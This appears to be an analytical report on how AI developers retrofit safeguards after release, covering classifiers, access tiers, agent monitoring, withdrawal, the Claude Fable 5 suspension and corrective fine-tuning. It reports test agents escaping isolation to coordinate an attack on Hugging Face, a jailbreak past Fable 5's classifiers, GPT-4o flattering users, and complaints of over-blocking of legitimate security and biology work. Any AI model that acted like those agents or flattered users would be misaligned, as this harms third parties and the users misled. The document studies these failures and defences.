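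Classifiers also stop only the harms that someone has written down. The list of allowed content that Anthropic used to train its chemical-weapons classifiers deliberately includes hacking into hospitals, making ransomware and planning a school shooting. These entries teach the classifier to confine itself to chemistry, and the model's refusal training has to deal with those other harms. If nobody has foreseen a danger, no classifier covers it until the developer notices it, writes the rules and trains one. There is also less evidence for classifiers outside conversation, since Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot on a fixed list of questions and left open how well the method works elsewhere.

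Finally, classifiers protect a model only when it runs on a server that applies them. Someone who steals the weights, like someone who downloads an open-weight model, has only the trained-in safeguards to get past. OpenAI lists controls against weight theft among its safeguards.

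## Access tiers, usage limits, monitoring and withdrawal

Besides using classifiers to check individual exchanges, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict who uses it, how often, with which features and for what purpose, and can withdraw it altogether. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts these measures into a toolkit for developers that discover a danger after release. The toolkit was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and is based on how computer-security teams respond to break-ins.

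O'Brien and colleagues expected testing before release to miss some dangers. Some problems appear only when a model meets real users and other companies' systems, and a deceptive model might behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. A deployed model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, as users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to tools.

In a hypothetical example, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long safe period. The higher limit makes agents (programs in which a model carries out a task by itself) practical for the first time, and journalists later find people using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the lower limit but exempts emergency services and other critical customers it had listed beforehand. It needs several months to identify the people responsible and add further controls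 before it can raise the limit again.

Software can apply such a restriction automatically, which is useful when a failure spreads faster than staff can react. Staff also need to be able to apply it themselves, because a threshold set in advance will miss some problems.

### Blocking some users and approving others

The narrowest correction is to block the account or internet address of someone who has misused the model. The block can take effect on that person's next request and affects almost no one else, but it does little against someone who returns under another name. It also works poorly when the person reaches the model through another company's app, because the model's developer sees only the app's account. O'Brien and colleagues say that restricting such users may require the app's maker to check their identities and share the data.

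An allowlist names the users who may have a form of access, so a developer can cut off the general public while keeping its known customers online. A developer without one has less selective options. When the US government barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone because, according to Techzine, it had no immediate way to verify who its users were.

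By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI ran allowlists for security professionals. These professionals exploit flaws to confirm they are real and take malicious software apart to see how it works, so their ordinary work can look like a criminal's. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the cyber safeguards on several Claude models for approved users, and OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak. Both companies set stricter conditions for offensive work such as penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.

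| Tier | Work it opens up | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and writing attack code | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |
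| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work much like Anthropic's first tier | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration tests and attack code, with access to specialised cyber models | Organisations |

After OpenAI approves a company for Daybreak, an administrator still has to switch it on for a particular project or group of staff. On the newest models, a request that names no tier gets the standard safeguards. This default keeps an approved company's customer-facing software from running under the looser safeguards by accident.

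OpenAI also sets the access tier required for fewer refusals separately for each model. Blue is enough for GPT-6 Sol, but the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red.

The companies can tighten the conditions for people they have already approved. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to add a physical security key to their accounts. Anthropic gave Defense Access users until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant sign-in methods and stop using long-lived API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model.

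O'Brien and colleagues anticipated the reason for these rules in another of their hypothetical cases. A company under attack considers keeping access open for the approved customers on its allowlist, but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

### What applicants give up

An individual who applies to Anthropic's programme needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts only the original physical document, not a scan or a driving licence stored on a phone. Some other Claude users can face similar checks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 also covers templates of a person's facial geometry.

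Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and must provide much more for the higher tiers. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it runs background checks, controls its testers' devices and restricts their outgoing network traffic. It must also provide evidence of its security work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.

Applicants also lose some privacy. Many companies have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep what they send. Anthropic normally requires retention from programme members so that it can look for misuse, and an earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with such agreements. Anthropic now lets organisations join without retention if they already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It also plans to let eligible organisations store the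 data in cloud systems they control. Daybreak customers have to arrange zero data retention separately from approval.

By default, both programmes cover only an organisation's internal security work. A security firm that wants to use Claude on a client's systems needs a second approval from Anthropic for each service it sells. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also rejects some applicants, and says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers because they are more likely to pass the capability on or put it to another use.

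Biology has its own access programmes, including Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* apply to organisations, whose proposed research must fit their institutional mission. The organisation makes declarations about its channels for reporting misconduct, its controls against insider threats and the named person who oversees access. It agrees to report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours and to cover third-party claims arising from use of its access that violates the terms. OpenAI may suspend the organisation without a refund.

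These terms make the laboratory partly responsible for preventing misuse by its staff. That is sensible, because OpenAI cannot tell from an identity check what an approved scientist will do later, and the laboratory can watch its staff more closely. But small laboratories without a compliance office will find the terms hardest to meet.

Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's scheme to the know-your-customer checks that banks perform. A bank confirms that a real person is behind each account, learns the customer's normal activity and examines risky customers more closely. But banks follow rules set by law, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI largely choose their own criteria and can change them.

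### The burden on honest users

The most pointed complaints come from people trying to fix security flaws. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to handing over his passport, losing any exemption from data retention and waiting days for an answer that might be no. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model on European servers, which confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the result. He points out that criminals can use such models without asking permission.

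Some of his trouble looks like a false positive, since Anthropic says its ordinary models can patch known flaws without special approval. But he also wanted to check whether published attack code would work against his services, which is closer to the work that requires Anthropic's approval. His account of the data rules is slightly too harsh, given the exemptions, but his description of the identity check is accurate.

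His argument about criminals is harder to answer. An access tier reduces risk only to the extent that the restricted model has dangerous abilities that freely available models lack. Freely available models can also write a one-line fix, so the restriction delayed him without protecting anyone. The difference may be large for finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, and there a short delay for honest specialists may be justified. A developer therefore has to keep checking what open-weight models can do and loosen restrictions on abilities those models already have.

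OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Faster approval reduces the burden without weakening the check. In October 2026 Anthropic aimed to answer all applications within seven business days. It later set a target of two days for Defense Access, which has no default limit on the number of users. The target for Red Team applications is two weeks, but high demand has made them take longer.

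### Limits on frequency and features

A developer can cap how many prompts a user sends, how many calls a model makes to outside software, or how many people and applications use the model. A sudden rise in volume is an obvious reason to add a cap. Companies already count usage for commercial reasons (on some Claude plans, the most capable models can account for up to half of the weekly allowance), so a new cap needs little engineering and can apply within minutes.

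Usage caps work against harms that depend on scale, such as mass-produced disinformation. They do much less against harms that need only one good answer, such as a dangerous biological or chemical design, for which O'Brien and colleagues recommend output filters. Caps burden heavy users, including businesses whose agents send far more requests than a person would.

Some limits are enforced automatically. If an organisation in either of Anthropic's two higher tiers exceeds its allowed number of users on the company's API console, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number is back within the limit. Automatic enforcement is fast and impartial, but a clerical mistake could interrupt an authorised test.

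The developer can restrict the features a service offers. It can shorten the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once, or end a conversation after a set number of exchanges. It can also stop customers from fine-tuning the model, prevent the model from setting itself new tasks, or remove tools such as web browsing. These restrictions are useful when a fault appears in long conversations or unsupervised work. However, they affect every user of the feature. A shorter context window, for example, makes it harder to analyse a long contract. They also can't prevent harm from a short conversation that needs no tools.

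O'Brien and colleagues also count fine-tuning a model to remove a dangerous ability as one of these measures, although it changes the weights and so takes longer than the others.

### Editing the system prompt

The quickest safeguard to add after deployment is a change to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. The developer writes a few sentences, tests them and deploys them, without a new classifier or training run.

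In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. According to its account, it changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, partly because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

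The edit partly fixed the problem while OpenAI replaced the weights, but the decision to replace them anyway suggests that instructions alone were not enough. OpenAI was also lucky that the older version flattered users less, because it could go back to that version instead of training a new one.

Instructions in a system prompt work only as well as the model has been trained to follow them. A jailbreak may get past them, and an instruction broad enough to stop every misuse would also block legitimate questions. Many business customers write their own system prompts when they call a model through the API, so a change to ChatGPT's instructions does not reach them.

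### Restrictions on use

A developer may also need to forbid particular uses, such as critical infrastructure, if a model proves unreliable there. It can publish a new policy in a day, but enforcing it takes longer because the developer has to know who is asking, and the same request may come from a student, a hospital or a fraudster. The ban most affects customers who have already built a product for the forbidden purpose, and customers who lie about their purpose may go undetected.

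Anthropic's cyber programme bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. It also has a restriction on client work that depends less on trust. A security firm may use Claude to produce a report or repaired code for a client, but the firm's staff must review the result before handing it over, and the client cannot prompt the model or see its raw output. The client therefore has no direct way to use the model for another purpose.

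### Watching agents that act

Unlike a chatbot, whose harmful answers do damage when somebody uses them, an agent with tools can do damage directly by running a command or logging in to a system. A monitor therefore has to examine the agent's sequence of actions as well as its text.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

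OpenAI described its new monitoring in an update on 18 August, which Infosecurity Magazine reported. The monitoring works in stages, like the classifiers that screen customers' requests. Classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, AI systems that analyse the agent's reasoning, its actions and the tools it used. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools.

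Thirty minutes would be a great improvement on nine days, but an agent can run many commands in half an hour. The thirty minutes are also counted from detection, so the target doesn't cover activity that the classifiers miss. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that an advanced model might evade ordinary monitoring and that developers might collect more data than they could examine.

For these reasons, OpenAI supplemented alerts by isolating the agents' workloads from one another and from the network, and it began testing those barriers continuously. It also paused some workloads that could run code or reach the internet. These controls apply to OpenAI's own development and testing, so they mostly burden its researchers. In August 2026, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

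### Withdrawing the model

The last resort is to shut a model down. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish several degrees of shutdown: removing the model from sale, cutting power to the computers that run it, destroying it and its data, and forbidding any new release until an independent reviewer approves. Deception by the model, or misuse on a scale that narrower restrictions can't contain, might trigger a shutdown.

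In one hypothetical example, someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and attackers use it to get past the filters on another company's more capable model. That company cannot fix its filters fast enough, so it removes all access to its model. It restores access after retraining its detection systems against attacks from the leaked model and testing them.

Early withdrawals caused little disruption because hardly anyone had built anything on the models. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launch in 2016, after it produced offensive messages, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, when it made up facts. Suddenly withdrawing a model that businesses have used for a year breaks their software and, in fields such as emergency response, could lead to deaths. It also sends customers to competitors, who may be less careful. Customers have time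 to move before a planned retirement, such as the one OpenAI has set for GPT-5.5-Cyber in February 2027, but not before an emergency withdrawal.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to prepare for withdrawal in advance. Developers should state in contracts that a model can be withdrawn, and critical customers should have a fallback, such as a less capable model or a human operator. These preparations also affect the ALARP calculation, since HSE counts a temporary shutdown as part of the sacrifice involved in a precaution. A developer with fallbacks ready sacrifices less by withdrawing a model and so has a weaker case for keeping a dangerous one in service.

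Withdrawing a model cannot recall answers users have already received or weights someone has copied. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from the whole toolkit for the same reason.

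## Claude Fable 5: safeguards changed after launch, June to September 2026

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic used classifiers, restricted access, monitoring and withdrawal on Claude Fable 5. It released the model on 9 June, suspended it three days later, restored it with a new classifier on 1 July and loosened its biology rules in August. Most of the evidence about how well these changes worked comes from Anthropic.

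### Launch with a weaker model in reserve

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At launch Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software, and gave everyone else Fable 5. The two products therefore differed only in their system-level safeguards.

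The main safeguards were classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, the service passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. This fallback inconveniences honest users less than a refusal would, because Opus 4.8 can answer most questions well, so a developer can set stricter classifiers than customers would otherwise tolerate.

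Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had tuned the classifiers strictly to release the model sooner, and it temporarily sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. It also required 30-day retention of all traffic to catch attacks spread over many requests. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them slow and expensive.

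### The hidden limits

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with building frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, Anthropic said it feared speeding up other developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that classifiers would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

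Many researchers objected to the secrecy. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model. Someone who tested it without knowing that Anthropic had weakened some answers would publish wrong results. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling".

Others objected to the restriction itself. Futurism reported that Will Brown, research lead at the start-up Prime Intellect, took it to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that if the aim is to stop AI from accelerating its own development, the company with the best model should stop using it for that work and let everyone else have it.

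Late on 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic apologised and agreed to end the secrecy. On 11 June its developer account announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, according to WinBuzzer (2026). This was a clear improvement for ordinary researchers, but it also lets anyone probing the classifier's limits see each time they have crossed them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely. The change did not address Howard's objection, because Anthropic still restricted outsiders while using the model in its own research.

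### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under national-security export controls. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its less capable models running.

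The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers used this method to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. But it argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

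Anthropic then tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same ones. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code. If these results are right, an attacker could have obtained everything the Amazon researchers did from other models. But because the targets were easy, the results don't show whether the technique would also have worked on harder ones.

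### The safety margin

Anthropic said the technique had unblocked only requests within Fable 5's safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To show what widening does with invented numbers, suppose a service receives a million requests, 200 of them harmful, and a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100.

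| The classifier blocks scores of | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and above | 150 | 50 | 500 |
| 50 and above | 190 | 10 | 8,000 |
| 20 and above | 199 | 1 | 60,000 |

When the boundary moves from 80 to 50, the safeguard blocks about 190 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. When it moves from 50 to 20, that figure rises to about 5,800. Whether the second move is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single missed request could do, and it could well be for a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

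The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks make a request look only slightly safer than it is, or unlock one specific behaviour. These may let a dangerous request through if the boundary lies close to the dangerous requests, but with a wide margin they release something that was probably harmless. Only a more serious jailbreak gets past the margin to something harmful.

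After Fable 5's return, Anthropic described which cybersecurity work its classifiers should block. They should block work that mostly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware. They should also block penetration testing and exploit development until Anthropic can better limit these to known professionals. Anthropic still blocks a large share of lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools already find, as a safety margin. It wants to allow debugging, repairing known flaws and investigating break-ins, and considers any blocks there probable errors.

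### A new classifier and a return

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier targeting the behaviour in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic's own measurement, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it does not estimate how well the classifier would block new ones. Anthropic also said that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

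According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, also reports that CAISI evaluated both versions, but the account of its verdict is Anthropic's. As worded, that verdict also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already bypassed.

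The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its suspension. Mythos 5 returned separately, starting with a group of US organisations that the government approved on 26 June. Fable 5's suspension included a review of Amazon's evidence and talks between Anthropic's executives and federal agencies, so the classifier may have taken less than 19 days to build. Installing it did not require a shutdown, since a developer can replace a classifier while the service runs. The government's order caused the suspension, so most of the disruption to customers should not be attributed to the retrofit.

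It is unclear whether Anthropic also changed the weights. The only repair it announced was the classifier. Infosecurity Magazine called the returning product a new version of Fable 5 but described no other technical change. The system card's change log, whose last entry is from 25 June, lists no new weights. In these accounts, Anthropic has not said that it left the weights unchanged. The episode therefore shows that a developer can announce and deploy a system-level repair in under three weeks, but not that the repair was the only change.

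The benefit of the repair is harder to establish than its speed. When the new classifier blocks a request, the service sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic said could already find the same vulnerabilities. By that account, the classifier prevented almost no harm in the cases Amazon reported, and it interrupted programmers more often. It may still have been worth adding if the technique would have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not show whether it would, and an ALARP assessment would need evidence about this.

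### Four criteria for severity

The dispute over Amazon's finding was partly about how severe a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act. The industry had no agreed scale for severity. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and it proposed four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts |
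| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique works on | One narrow target | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Needs specialist knowledge | Already public |

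The assessor adds up the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain scores zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits a basic ability that would take a long time to patch. The draft therefore treats the same weakness as more serious when a developer cannot fix it with a retrofit. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

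Anthropic illustrated the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model jailbroken to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored highly, but finding it today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

This comparison addresses the complaint of security workers who turn to open-weight models when Claude refuses. But as developers release stronger models, the baseline rises, and each new jailbreak adds less to what attackers already have, even while the total danger grows. The draft also suits Anthropic's position in June, because if weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding would probably rank as informational. Outside assessors would have to check the comparison with other models, since the whole rating can depend on it.

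### Loosening the biology rules

Users complained about excessive blocking from the first day. When a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June, the question triggered a fallback, but by the next day the model answered it normally. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and that skilled attackers could disguise such work as ordinary research.

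Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Students, clinicians and people asking about laboratory results or symptoms should notice the difference most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers needed a verified-access programme.

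The 85% figure measures how often users met a fallback. A safety assessor also needs to know how often the classifier misses requests it should catch. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement did not give the miss rate before or after the change.

The looser biology rules arrived about two months after launch, whereas the stricter cyber classifier took under three weeks. The June change was more urgent because the product was suspended, while in August it was only irritating to use. Loosening a classifier is also harder in principle. A developer that tightens one can accept some extra false positives, as Anthropic did in June, but a developer that loosens one has to show that the change lets nothing dangerous through.

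### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives*, 2026). It was a new model with its own weights, not a patch to Fable 5. Anthropic kept the earlier model's biological safeguards and revised the cyber ones. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, Anthropic said the changes cut cyber false positives by 60%.

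That figure also rests on Anthropic's word. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model attributes the improvement to a revised policy as well as better detection. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks them from doing so in compiled programs, where attackers more often have to work. Less than three months earlier, the government had ordered restrictions over a bypass that mostly produced a list of vulnerabilities, and Anthropic was now openly offering much of that work to the public. Exploit development remained blocked. The classifiers were also still more likely to interrupt a user than those on Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking and Anthropic kept a wide safety margin.

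Some weaknesses in the weights remained in Fable 5.1. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic found that it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely corrected this by editing its chat service's system prompt and said it would address the problem in training for future releases. In September, it reported that the system prompt still improved Fable 5.1's behaviour on this subject. On a broader test of single harmful requests, run without the classifiers or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time, against 96.94% for Fable 5. With the chat service's system prompt, both scored about 99.5%. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

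## Changing behaviour by further training

Further training takes longer to prepare than a system prompt edit, such as the one that reduced Fable 5's weakness in conversations about self-harm. It can also disrupt behaviour that was already satisfactory. But the correction becomes part of the weights, so it also reaches people who use the model through another company's app, once that company adopts the new version.

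### How a model learns to refuse

Contractors, experts or an existing model write the example conversations for supervised fine-tuning. In some, a person asks for a nerve-agent recipe and gets a brief refusal. The training software compares the model's predictions with each example, fragment by fragment, and adjusts the weights to make the example more likely. The examples also need to include harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones, such as the pharmacology student's, with full answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse any question that mentions nerve agents.

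No collection covers every phrasing, so developers also train on comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, each training item has a prompt $x$, a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$. Training reduces this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

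Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training began. The quantity falls as the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to $\pi_0$. $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from its starting point. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift is enough to make the quantity small, which suits a developer who wants to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone.

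In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the training system rates them, and the weights change so that highly rated answers become more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. This training need not reward refusals. OpenAI trains recent models to give what it calls safe completions, the most helpful answers that stay within its safety rules. Such an answer could explain how a nerve agent acts but leave out how to make one.

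A developer can also train a model from written rules. The Frontier Model Forum gives Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment as examples. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains on the rewritten answers. The AI-judged comparisons of answers follow this step.

Deliberative alignment applies to models that reason before they answer. A model with the safety policy in its prompt writes out reasoning that applies the relevant rule. The developer then trains the model on that reasoning with the policy removed from the prompt, so it learns to recall the rule and work through it. This can help with requests phrased in unfamiliar ways, since the model has learned a rule as well as examples. But the rule is in the weights, so changing it takes another training run, whereas the policy that OpenAI's Safety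 Reasoner reads can be changed without retraining.

### What a repair run involves

When a deployed model behaves badly, the developer trains it further from its existing weights to correct the fault. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps: defining the problem, measuring it, checking the definitions with outside experts, training the model and changing the product, and measuring again.

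Rare failures can be hard to measure. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message. OpenAI therefore also tests models on conversations chosen because they are likely to draw bad answers.

A single release often combines several changes. OpenAI tests minor adjustments separately, merges them into one model and checks it for regressions, which are things the new weights do worse than the old ones. GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. In spring 2025 OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding and conversation, had experienced staff try the model, and ran safety tests that could block a release. It then gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage. A model that passes becomes a new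 snapshot, which customers still have to move to.

Further training can be very short compared with pretraining, which runs a frontier model through trillions of fragments of text and uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an automated researcher tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples.

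Repairing a commercial product takes much longer because of the work around the training. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 replaced a version dated 15 August, seven weeks earlier. More than 170 clinicians contributed over several months by writing ideal answers, rating the models' responses or giving advice. OpenAI did not report the training time separately, but expert work and testing will probably take up much of the schedule for a repair.

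### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 came out of the same process. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

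For example, suppose a user asks whether to leave a job to sell a doubtful invention. In this hypothetical case, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Training with equal weights therefore makes flattery more likely, although nobody asked for it and both signals are reasonable.

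The tests before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Their approval was weak evidence, because user approval had also helped push the model towards flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although it had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

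In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods as well as its system prompts. It also promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It said it would announce subtle updates, since it had not announced the GPT‑4o update in advance.

Every training run meant to repair a model risks creating a new danger, as HSE accepts a retrofit can. A faulty classifier can block the wrong requests or miss dangerous ones, but a faulty training run can change how the model treats all its users.

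### OpenAI's repair for people in distress

The 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5 targeted conversations with people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, were thinking of suicide, or had become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and used them in training and testing. For a user who believed that passing aircraft were stealing his thoughts, the desired answer took his fear seriously, said that no aircraft could do this, and suggested people he could contact.

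OpenAI measured the change in three ways. Each automated test had more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Subject | Acceptable answers in the automated test, August version → October version | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in poor answers in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
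| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% | 80% |

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version scored low by design, and almost any different model would do somewhat better. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so their figures also include other differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The live-traffic figures are OpenAI's estimates, and the one for self-harm also reflects other safeguards from the same period, when OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. All nine comparisons still favour the new model, so the repair very likely worked, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

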